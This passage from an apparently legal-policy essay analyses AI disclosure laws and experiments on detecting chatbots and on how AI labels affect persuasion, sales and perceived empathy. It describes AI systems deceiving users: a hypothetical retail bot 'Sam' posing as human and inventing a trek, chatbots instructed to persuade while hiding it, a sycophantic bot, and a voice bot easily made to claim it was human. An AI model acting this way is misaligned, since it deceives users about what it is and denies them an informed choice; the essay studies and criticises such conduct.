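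The setting can matter as much as the wording. *AI or Human?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people interacted with a robot controlled by either a human operator or an AI. In 136 trials, participants took the human operator for an AI 50 times and the AI for a human only 15 times. A robot body probably makes people expect a machine, even when a human controls it.

So nobody can certify that a model itself is lawful to use without a notice. Suppose a software firm tests its "Store Assistant" and finds that 2 percent of shoppers take it for a person. A retailer then buys the product, renames it Sam, and gives it a photograph and a hobby. The firm can no longer rely on its result, even though the model hasn't changed. An EU provider that relied on the exemption would be wise to stop its business customers from making such changes, or to build in a notice that they can't remove.

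### Whether a conditional duty becomes a universal one

If people recognise an AI no better than chance, almost every bot would mislead far more than 15 percent of its users, so a duty that depends on deception would require almost every company to give notice. Yan and colleagues found that participants did no better than chance at any of the three tasks, whether the AI agents were supportive or argumentative. People who knew more about AI did no better than the rest, and neither did younger or more educated people. The European Commission keeps its exemption for obvious AI narrow for much the same reason.

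However, people can perform at chance without being misled. Someone who suspects every voice of being a machine can't tell humans from AIs, but no bot has deceived that person. In the robot experiment, participants were right in 52 percent of trials, which is statistically no better than guessing, yet less than a quarter of their mistakes were of the kind that a disclosure law addresses. Chance-level detection does not by itself show that most people believe the AI is human. A court would need separate figures for how often people took AIs for humans and humans for AIs.

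The argument also holds only for bots that imitate people. Maine's condition exempts BootBot and the many other chatbots that sound like bots. It gives companies a reason to stop imitating people, which is arguably a better outcome than a small notice under a photo of a person.

The argument seems largely right for bots that imitate people. The evidence suggests that a large share of people will believe a bot is human if it has a human name, a face and a life story, unless the setting gives it away. The condition then does little except make the state pay for a survey before it can enforce the law. A legislature could get nearly the same coverage more cheaply by requiring a notice from any bot that presents itself as a person.

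### Whether the duty wears away

The opposite prediction is that conditional duties will apply less often as people come to assume that software answers every chat. American law allows for this because the FTC's standard considerations include how familiar the public is with the product. If the share of customers who mistake an unlabelled bot for a person fell from 50 percent to 4 percent over ten years, a retailer that changed nothing could go from being almost certain to lose a case to being relatively safe.

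Customer service is a likely place for this to start, because it accounted for about 90 percent of the uncertain encounters that people described for *RealityTest*. Those people no longer assumed the other party was human, but they hadn't concluded that they were talking to a machine.

The European Commission replies that people can know AI exists without recognising it in a conversation. This reply works for the EU rule but not for Maine's, which depends on a false belief, because a shopper who is merely unsure doesn't hold one. The Commission also expects an AI to identify itself partway through a conversation if the user seems confused about what it is, even if the user hasn't asked.

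In *Lavie*, the California Court of Appeal discussed an earlier case about a bank that calculated yearly interest using a 360-day year. The method may have been customary among bankers, but that did not establish that the public understood it. By the same reasoning, a retailer defending Sam would have to show that shoppers know most of its competitors use bots and apply that knowledge to the chat in front of them. Showing only that competitors use bots would not be enough.

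Changing expectations would also do little to excuse a bot that actively pretends to be human. A customer who expects software but then hears how Sam's feet held up on a trek last summer has a reason to doubt that expectation. Changing expectations could mainly weaken the duty to disclose for bots that merely stay silent.

Disclosure laws might even reverse the trend. If every bot has to identify itself, a shopper who sees no notice can reasonably conclude that a person is typing. A missing notice would then mislead more people than it did before the law. This prediction depends on people knowing about the law and on companies mostly obeying it.

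Wider suspicion would not leave people better informed either. Yan and colleagues' participants labelled 28 percent of their human teammates as AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, the most common answer was "AI" for five of the eight human recordings and "human" for six of the eight artificial ones. If everyone became more suspicious, fewer people would hold the false belief that Maine's law targets, but customers would know no more about whether a human or an AI was answering them. That may be acceptable if the only purpose of disclosure is to prevent fraud, but it is not if the purpose is to let people make an informed choice.

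### Whether numbers can settle the question

On the normative reading of the test, no survey settles the case. The retailer could argue that a 50 percent misidentification rate proves only that half its customers weren't paying attention. The FTC's lawyers could ask the agency to condemn Sam's photograph without a survey, since the FTC does not generally require outside evidence of how consumers understand a message.

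The objection is correct but incomplete, because what a careful person could have noticed is partly a question of fact. Yan and colleagues trained software on features of the conversations, and it picked out the AI in 95 percent of the groups that had one AI and two humans. The conversations therefore contained clues, such as the AI's positive tone and its lower use of function words (small words like "the" and "of"). People tended to suspect teammates who answered quickly, but speed was not a reliable sign of an AI in those groups.

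A judge who thinks that a reasonable shopper would have spotted Sam should therefore have to explain how. The judge could point to Sam's speed, but the retailer can add a delay. Relying on the frequency of function words would require shoppers to check something that none of them check. Each participant in Yan and colleagues' study judged only two teammates, which is too few to show whether someone has a talent for detection, so the study's further conclusion that poor detection was uniform across participants is too strong.

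The case law doesn't require consumers to be very vigilant either. The California Court of Appeal accepts that a reasonable consumer may be "unwary or trusting". It also quotes a 1948 US Supreme Court decision under which a seller can't escape a finding of fraud just because exceptionally sharp readers could have worked out the truth.

The European Commission doesn't require a survey either, but it bases its hypothetical average user on facts about the real audience. A provider that assumed its customers were alert would have trouble defending that assumption if a survey showed that half of them hadn't realized they were talking to an AI.

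Numbers are most persuasive when they are very high or very low. A judge can easily dismiss 20 mistaken customers in 1,000 as unreasonable, but dismissing 500 would mean calling half the public careless. At 200, the case may well depend on the judge's own view of how careful people should be to protect themselves. The Third Circuit set aside a figure of about 18 percent in the Havana Club case, but that bottle had a clear label, while Sam's chat window has no clear label.

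### The evidence a regulator or court would need

Andrews and Maronick (1995) quote a 1984 decision in which the FTC preferred "direct evidence of what consumers actually thought" when they read an advertisement. The equivalent for Sam is a survey of the retailer's customers just after they have used the actual chat window, with its name, photograph and typing delays. Turing tests can't replace this survey because their judges are forewarned and their personas are different.

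The retailer or regulator would randomly assign customers to either the existing version of Sam or a control version. Nobody would mention AI until the chat was over. The survey would first ask an open question, such as "Who or what answered you?", and then offer a choice of a person, an AI, both in turn or "not sure". Starting with the list could put the idea of a chatbot into people's heads.

The control group filters out wrong answers that the bot didn't cause, such as the false memories of an AI label in the persuasion experiment. Some of Sam's customers would also say they had talked to a person even after a plain AI notice. Suppose 200 in 1,000 say so without the notice and 60 in 1,000 say so with it. The missing notice then accounts for the difference of 140 customers, or 14 percent. Subtracting the control group's wrong answers lowers the retailer's result from 20 percent, well above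 the *Firestone* figure, to just below it.

The result depends heavily on which control the survey uses:

- **The same Sam with a plain AI notice** shows how many people the missing notice misleads. This is the right comparison for a disclosure law.
- **The same bot without the name and photograph** shows what the persona adds. It also subtracts everyone who assumes that a person answers every chat, so it understates the effect of staying silent.
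- **A real human agent** is the usual comparison in detection research but the wrong one here. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, people labelled 56 percent of the humans and 52 percent of the AIs as human. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that the AIs had misled nobody.

A similar dispute arose in a case about advertisements for Ab Force, an electronic belt for the stomach muscles. The seller objected that the survey didn't control for what people already believed. Staff lawyers at the FTC (2004) replied that such a control was unnecessary without evidence that those beliefs had affected the results, or where the seller had clearly meant to exploit them. The second reason fits Sam well. People have long believed that a smiling face in a chat window belongs to the person typing, and the retailer chose the photograph with such customers in mind. If the control version carries an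 AI notice, the result still includes their mistake.

The parties would also argue about whom to leave out of the survey. The Ab Force survey excluded 81 people who couldn't name the product right after watching the advertisement twice, and the administrative judge accepted this. Sam's survey would need a similar rule for customers who left after one message, and the researchers should set it before seeing any answers. They would also have to recruit older customers and children deliberately if the shop attracts them. Yan and colleagues, for example, accepted nobody under 18 or over 65.

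Sample size matters most when the result is near the threshold. With 1,000 customers in each group, the 14 percent in the example has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true figure could be from 11 to 17 percent. The *Novartis* survey had 432 people. If a sample of that size were split evenly between two groups, the range would be about 8 to 20 percent, which covers almost the whole disputed zone. The company would also need to repeat the survey after any real change to the persona or the model.

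A survey on this scale makes sense only for bots like the Store Assistant, where honest people could disagree about the impression it gives.

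## What changes when people are told

Suppose the retailer adds a plain notice that Sam is an AI. Lawmakers expect the notice to help shoppers decide how much to trust Sam and whether to look for a human instead. Experiments only partly support this. People who thought they were dealing with a person tend to buy less, cooperate less and take less comfort from kind words once they are told. The notice changes very little for people who had already guessed, and it usually leaves an AI's arguments as convincing as before.

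### An AI label on a persuasive chatbot

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a close test of the EU rule, run in the last week of July 2026, just before the rule began to apply. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The bot always had the same instructions, and only the notice differed.

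| What people saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a banner identifying the bot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the bot's persuasive purpose and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label by itself had no measurable effect. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect under 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out anything larger in either direction. People also felt about as warm towards the bot, and about as manipulated by it, with the label as without it.

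People noticed the label. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds before anyone could continue, the banner ran above and below the chat, and 97.8 percent of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards. Many people who saw no label also remembered one, but correcting for such false memories lowers the figure by only about one percentage point.

The more likely explanation is that the label was redundant, since nearly everyone recognised the chatbot without it. The result therefore provides little evidence of how disclosure would affect a shopper who firmly believes that Sam is a person, or someone who picks up the phone and hears a friendly voice. It also can't show whether a label puts people off starting a conversation, because participants had to complete two rounds of chat before they could leave.

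### Persuasion when people are unsure

Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because labels have also failed to weaken arguments when people didn't already know who was making them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

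Among readers who weren't told who wrote the message, 39 percent thought a person had, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and almost 95 percent of those who saw it believed it. The messages still moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average, and the AI label changed that by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. Among older readers, however, messages labeled as AI-written moved opinion about three points less than those labeled as human-written.

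Those readers saw a written message and had no conversation, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering description than any chatbot law requires. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested live chats in which GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Under either description, confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. But "expert" was vague. Only 45 percent of the people given that description clearly described a human in their comments afterwards, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

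A label may change so little partly because these chatbots persuade with facts, and a statistic is just as strong when it comes from software. In *Just the Facts* (2026), factual argument was associated with larger drops in conspiracy belief, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not explain the drops. If this is right, a label should matter more when an argument rests on the speaker's experience or goodwill, as when Sam claims to have worn the boots.

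A newer experiment did find a difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI. Others believed they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers kept up this pretence with delays, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew, and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a human.

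Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, on the theory that people are less defensive with a machine that can't look down on them. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left the more trusting ones. But the study is also the best evidence about people who were fooled, and it suggests that disclosure can weaken persuasion on a subject people care about.

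Making an AI less persuasive by disclosing that it is not human can be good or bad, depending on what the AI is arguing for. In this case the AI was correcting false beliefs, so people who knew they were talking to an AI ended up believing more falsehoods than those who didn't.

### Telling people what the AI is for

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only the notice that disclosed the chatbot's purpose worked. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change people's opinions, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the one not to admit any of this. This notice cut the shift in opinion by about half, and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

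People who read the notice argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. They also judged the campaign behind the bot more harshly and favoured stronger penalties against it. To decide how hard to resist, people need to know what a speaker wants, which the label "AI" doesn't tell them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* fits this pattern, since people who came to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive.

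Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest keeping the AI notice and adding a disclosure of purpose, an idea borrowed from the EU's regulation on political advertising. That regulation, which doesn't cover chatbots, requires an advertisement to include its sponsor's name and, if it uses personal data for targeting, an explanation of the targeting logic.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers promoted a random fifth of the books, so a reader who ignored the promotion would choose a promoted book about 20 percent of the time.

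| How the books were promoted | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

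(The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

The warning and the labels lowered the chatbot's success by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real fall of ten points, but even then the labelled chatbot would have promoted books far more successfully than the unlabelled search page. A chatbot that hid its intentions sold fewer promoted books, though hardly anybody caught it doing so.

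Disclosing a purpose worked for politics and not for books, perhaps because a reader who likes the sound of a novel has little reason to refuse it when somebody has paid to promote it, whereas a voter may well resent a hidden campaign. The notices also differed. The political card spelled out the bot's instructions, while the shopping labels marked products, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people never connected "Sponsored" with bias in the chatbot's advice.

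Sam is closer to the bookseller. Everyone knows that a shop is trying to sell boots, so a notice of that would be as redundant as an AI label on an obvious bot. But customers would learn something new from a notice that Sam recommends the boots with the highest profit margin.

Disclosure of purpose also depends on the company describing its purpose honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Disclosing purpose would weaken a health ministry's chatbot as well as a propagandist's.

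### Purchases and cooperation

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from a bot or a human worker. Bots that did not say they were bots sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

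Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although disclosure did not change its competence. People who had used AI before reacted less strongly. That is a reason to expect a smaller effect today, when more than a billion people use AI and few would be startled by a call from one.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from a later field experiment, in which a Chinese freight platform's voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot reduced the chance of a response by about 11 percent. The two figures are not comparable enough to show a trend, because a driver looking for work has good reason to hear out any caller, and responding to a call is a smaller step than buying something. The calls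 also probably took place before ChatGPT came out, since the article's manuscript number dates from 2022. How much a notice reduces sales to customers who use AI every day is still unknown.

The standard way to study cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect whatever the other does. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds against a human or a bot. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

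When players thought the bot was human, it got more cooperation out of them than real humans did. When they knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated that advantage. These players didn't become more cooperative over the 50 rounds, even though the bot kept rewarding cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this didn't increase cooperation either. Since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, their prejudice against the bot probably cost them money.

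These games took place in the winter of 2017–18, with a bot that chose moves but didn't talk. *When Trust Collides* (2025) returned to the prisoner's dilemma with agents based on language models, and it cites earlier research in which AI agents that disclosed their identity won more trust. So disclosure doesn't necessarily reduce cooperation, and the effect presumably depends in part on the bot's reputation at the time.

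### Comfort from a machine

Labeling a message as AI-written reduces the value of sympathy more reliably than the value of argument. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. People rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. The difference was greatest for messages that expressed shared feeling or care. Even without a label, people who came to suspect that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply felt less supported by it.

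Labels have a similar, fairly small effect on how people judge medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated advice as more empathic and more reliable when it was labelled as written by a human. The gap was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 58 times in 100. Advice labelled as written by a human and an AI together was rated no higher than advice labelled as written by AI alone, so a clinic may gain little by adding that a doctor was involved.

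Other experiments found little or no penalty. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for someone facing a break-up. Advice written by GPT-4 scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label, a difference that did not meet their threshold for significance. Under either label, it scored higher than advice written by humans. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers still preferred the AI's replies after learning who wrote them.

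The readers in those two experiments were judging words meant for somebody else. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment from the Rubin line of research in which participants had shared an emotional experience of their own and were waiting for a reply. This difference may well explain the disagreement, because people who receive a sympathetic letter also want somebody to have meant it, while an onlooker can admire it simply as a piece of writing.

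People act on that wish when they can. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly let people choose between replies from two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" and "AI". People picked the human deck more often, yet rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose them. This is perhaps the best argument for disclosure in the literature, because people can't act on a preference for human company if nobody tells them which is which. An experiment that measures only persuasion would miss that benefit.

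### What the losses mean

A fall in sales when a bot identifies itself is good evidence that its identity is material in the legal sense, but it also gives the company a reason to hide that identity. Luo's business school announced the finding under the headline *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*. A company that would lose 11 responses in 100 might disclose voluntarily to protect its reputation, but one that would lose 80 sales in 100 probably won't unless it expects to be caught, even though its customers are the ones who most want to know. Ballot and colleagues see the same temptation for propagandists.

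Companies can also comply in ways that weaken the effect of disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing late in the call reduced the damage to sales. Sellers will find late disclosure attractive, but regulators should not, because the customer has already heard the pitch by then. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding interjections and filler words to the bot's speech made drivers more responsive, even when the bot had disclosed what it was. If a rule requires only a sentence at the start, the company can still use the rest of the call to make people forget the disclosure.

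A company might object that the losses come from prejudice and that the notice makes trust less accurate. Luo's bots were as good as skilled staff, and the players who distrusted the game-playing bot ended up poorer. The objection is partly right, because a notice doesn't indicate how good the AI is. People who see it lower their trust by an amount that depends on their existing opinion of AI, and that amount may be too large for a competent sales bot and too small for a flattering one.

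Still, customers are entitled to their prejudice against bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with bots can decide whether to accept some deception in return for better results. But asking them during the exchange would give the bot away, so they would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where everyone accepts not knowing who is playing. They concede that the screen also makes hiring fairer, whereas hiding a bot's identity improves efficiency but somewhat compromises respect and dignity. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the experiment in Nature Middle East, hoped people would have a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the exchange could cause material or psychological harm.

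### Noticing a notice and using it

A person can read a notice, believe it and remember it without doing anything differently. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

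Other participants saw a blunter banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective, but they were just as sure that they had been in the right and no more inclined to apologise. Neither banner made people feel any less understood or cared for, and flattery may influence people through that feeling. The finding matters for laws that rely on repeated reminders to protect users who are distressed or attached to a chatbot.

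Salvi and colleagues found the same gap in shoppers' choices. At the end, each shopper could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. Among people who had chatted with a persuasive bot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had seen "Sponsored" labels all along, as if they had learned nothing from the labels.

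People often don't take in the information. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, 288 of 931 paid participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions, though most of them had received three reminders of who had supposedly written the advice.

Habituation, the "banner blindness" that worries the European Commission, should make this worse. The worry is reasonable but has little evidence behind it, because these experiments tested people in a single session, when the notice was fresh. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list repeated exposure among the things that could weaken their disclosure of purpose. To test for habituation, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and vary how many notices they see, including notices on bots that nobody could mistake for a person. If people who see notices on obvious bots start to ignore the ones on convincing bots, that would be a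 good reason to exempt the obvious bots.

As people get used to these notices, a statement of purpose may lose more of its effect than the word "AI". People can take in the word at a glance, but a statement of purpose takes longer to read, and few shops will make customers look at one for ten seconds before they can ask about a delivery.

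## Duties triggered by context

How people react to learning that an AI is answering depends a good deal on the purpose of the conversation. Legislators who use a context trigger therefore require a notice only in settings where people are most likely to care who is answering or to suffer from a mistake. California chose sales and elections in 2018, and Utah later chose consumer transactions and licensed professions. How much these laws protect people depends mostly on their wording.

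### California's 2018 bot law

The central provision, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits some uses of bots to communicate online with people in California. Whoever uses the bot must intend to mislead the other person about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A prosecutor has to prove all of these elements, and each one excludes some undisclosed bots. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

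As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) summarises the definition, an online account counts as a bot only if it runs automatically and people produce almost none of its activity. An account where employees write a substantial share of the messages is therefore not a bot. A voice on the telephone is not a bot either, because "online" means public websites and apps. The law would not have covered phone calls made by Google's Duplex, even though it passed in the same year as the uproar over Duplex.

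The intent requirement excuses a company that never thought about the matter. Suppose the retailer rented its chat agent from a software firm, and the name "Sam" and the photograph came with the product. The retailer may have misled thousands of shoppers without intending to. Emails in which the marketing team discussed how to make Sam pass for human would show intent, but a prosecutor would have to open an investigation to find them. DLA Piper's lawyers think the required intent and purpose may often be hard to prove.

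The strangest element is the required purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". Read literally, the law doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be human but tells the truth about everything else. A prosecutor could reply that a personal recommendation is partly a message about the person making it, so a false identity makes the content false too. That argument is reasonable, but it requires a loose reading of the statute.

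The last element is an aim to influence a sale or a vote. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, write that lawyers have generally read the sales half to cover any customer-service bot. That reading seems too broad for a bot that only tracks parcels. Schwartz (2019), a litigator, expected the law to leave public-service bots largely unaffected. The political half covers votes, not opinions in general. The canvassing chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment argued for policies but did not ask for votes, so a similar bot in California could probably pose as human legally.

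The law itself sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You?* (2018) predicted that the attorney general, and perhaps district and city attorneys, would enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. More than seven years after the law took effect, no prosecutor appears to have brought a publicised case under it. This is probably because a prosecutor would have to prove so many elements, though it could instead mean that companies obey the law.

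In 2025, California Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed AB 410, which would have required bots to identify themselves whatever the conversation was about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) cites a voice bot from the company Bland AI. WIRED magazine tested the bot in a mock call from a dermatology office and easily got it to claim it was human. The 2018 law would not have applied to a real call of that kind, because the call takes place on the phone and need not sell anything. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

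### Removing intent in New Jersey and California

New Jersey's legislators started from nearly the same text as California's. The marked-up bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2020), shows that a Senate committee removed both the intent to mislead and the purpose of deceiving people about content as conditions for disclosure in November 2019. The remaining text requires disclosure of a sales bot at the outset. It also covers bots that seek support for a candidate, a party or a public question in an election.

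The prosecutor no longer has to show what the company knew or intended, or even that a reasonable person would be misled, so the duty also applies to bots that fool nobody. BootBot, the version of Sam with a robot's name and picture, must still notify shoppers in New Jersey, though its name might count as notice. The penalty is $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that.

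California took a different approach in AB 1609, the 2026 law on customer service at large companies. The final text, on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) page, contains two separate rules, neither of which mentions intent. One bans representing a customer-service chatbot as human, and the other requires a clear notice if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" into thinking it is human.

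As late as June, the bill's second rule required a notice where a reasonable person "would be misled", the phrase in California's companion-chatbot law. The final version is closer to the FTC's deception test, and violations should be easier to prove. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and billing, so it wouldn't cover a call like the dermatology one from a large hospital either.

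AB 1609 also lets customers respond to the notice by asking for a human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites a survey in which 81 percent of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. People tend to overstate their patience in surveys, but the result is consistent with the experiments in which people chose human replies when they could. New York City has proposed a similar right, which would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a human (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*).

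### Utah's two tiers

Utah's first AI disclosure law, *Generative artificial intelligence* (Utah Code, 2024), required anyone using generative AI in an activity covered by the state's consumer-protection statutes to disclose it if the other person asked. Professionals whose occupation requires a state licence or certificate had to disclose it prominently, without being asked, whenever they used it to deal with a client.

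In 2025 the legislature replaced this law with SB 226, which kept the two tiers but narrowed both. The new chapter, the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies the general rule only to suppliers in consumer transactions. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the old rule also covered dealings between businesses and with employees, and the new one excludes sales of securities and insurance. The customer's question must now be a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. "Are you a real person?" would surely qualify, but "What time do you finish work?" probably wouldn't, although a customer who asks it may well believe they are talking to a human.

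Professionals must now give the unprompted notice only in a "high-risk" interaction, where the AI collects sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or gives personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. The chapter's examples of such advice are financial, legal, medical and mental-health advice. The notice must be given before a written exchange starts, or aloud at the start of a spoken one.

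That timing creates a difficulty because a conversation can become high-risk after it starts. Suppose a dentist uses a chatbot to book appointments. Offering a slot on Tuesday is not high-risk, so no notice is due. But if the patient then mentions a heart condition and the bot records it, the bot has collected health data, and the dentist should have given notice before the first message. The dentist can't know in advance which patients will do this, so the sensible answer is to disclose to all of them. The legislature's narrowing of the rule therefore gives less relief than the text suggests to anyone who wants to be sure of complying.

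The upper tier also leaves a gap because it binds only people who provide services in a regulated occupation. If a lawyer's chatbot advises a client about a will, the client must get a notice. If a budgeting app gives the same advice with no lawyer involved, the seller doesn't have to disclose the AI until somebody asks. Utah filled part of the gap with a separate 2025 law, HB 452, which MultiState describes as requiring mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

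SB 226 also created the safe harbour, or protection from enforcement, for businesses whose AI discloses what it is at the start and throughout. It covers both tiers. A greeting alone isn't enough, but a greeting with a permanent "AI assistant" label probably is. Disclosing "throughout" is harder on the phone, and the state's consumer-protection division can write rules on what counts.

The safe harbour may matter more than either duty. A company that discloses only when asked depends on its model to recognise every clear question and answer it truthfully. A label removes that risk, so cautious companies have good reason to give every customer the notice that the law requires only on request.

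The division can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order it to give up the money it made. A business can't defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that the AI made the false statement. But the rules may expire. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) reports that another bill postponed the automatic repeal of the state's AI policy act from May 2025 to July 2027. If that date applies to the new chapter too, the legislature has about seven months left to renew it.

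### Sam in three states

Suppose Sam's retailer is a national chain with more than $500 million in revenue and customers in all three states. The table shows how four versions of its chat agent, none of which gives an AI notice, would probably fare once AB 1609 is in force.

| What the chat agent does | California, 2018 law | California, AB 1609 | Utah | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a human name and photograph, answers truthfully | Probably lawful | Breach | No notice due yet | Breach |
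| Also claims to have worn the boots on a trek | Probably a breach | Breach | No notice due yet | Breach |
| Dodges the question "Are you a real person?" | Evidence of intent | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Is called BootBot, with a drawing of a robot | Lawful | Lawful | No notice due yet | Notice due, unless the name is enough |

Under California's 2018 law, the duty to disclose depends on the story about the trek. The photograph may show intent to mislead people about Sam's identity, but a truthful answer about sizes doesn't deceive anyone about the content. The trek story is false content meant to sell boots. The retailer could still argue that it never told the model to invent a trek, but that would be hard to believe if its instructions gave Sam a hiking hobby.

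AB 1609 makes the chain's position much simpler, because a smiling photograph beside a human name probably represents that the chatbot is human. A notice would satisfy the second rule, but the chain might also have to remove the photograph to satisfy the first. A shop with ten employees using the same software and photograph would have to comply only with the 2018 law and the general ban on deception.

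Utah is lenient on disclosure. Sam can serve shoppers there under a human name for years, as long as nobody clearly asks whether Sam is an AI. But the chapter leaves other remedies in place, so the state could still treat the photograph or the trek as an ordinary deceptive practice.

Suppose a shopper in Salt Lake City tells Sam that diabetes has left them with numb feet and asks which boots are safe. Sam is collecting health data and giving advice that could affect whether the shopper gets a foot ulcer. The exchange meets Utah's definition of a high-risk interaction, but the retailer doesn't practise a regulated occupation, so it still doesn't have to tell the shopper that Sam is an AI.

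### Telephone calls

US rules for phone calls are piecemeal. Utah's chapter covers audio. AB 1609 covers voice agents and requires the notice to be in the medium the chatbot uses, so on a call it must be spoken. Both deal with companies serving their customers.

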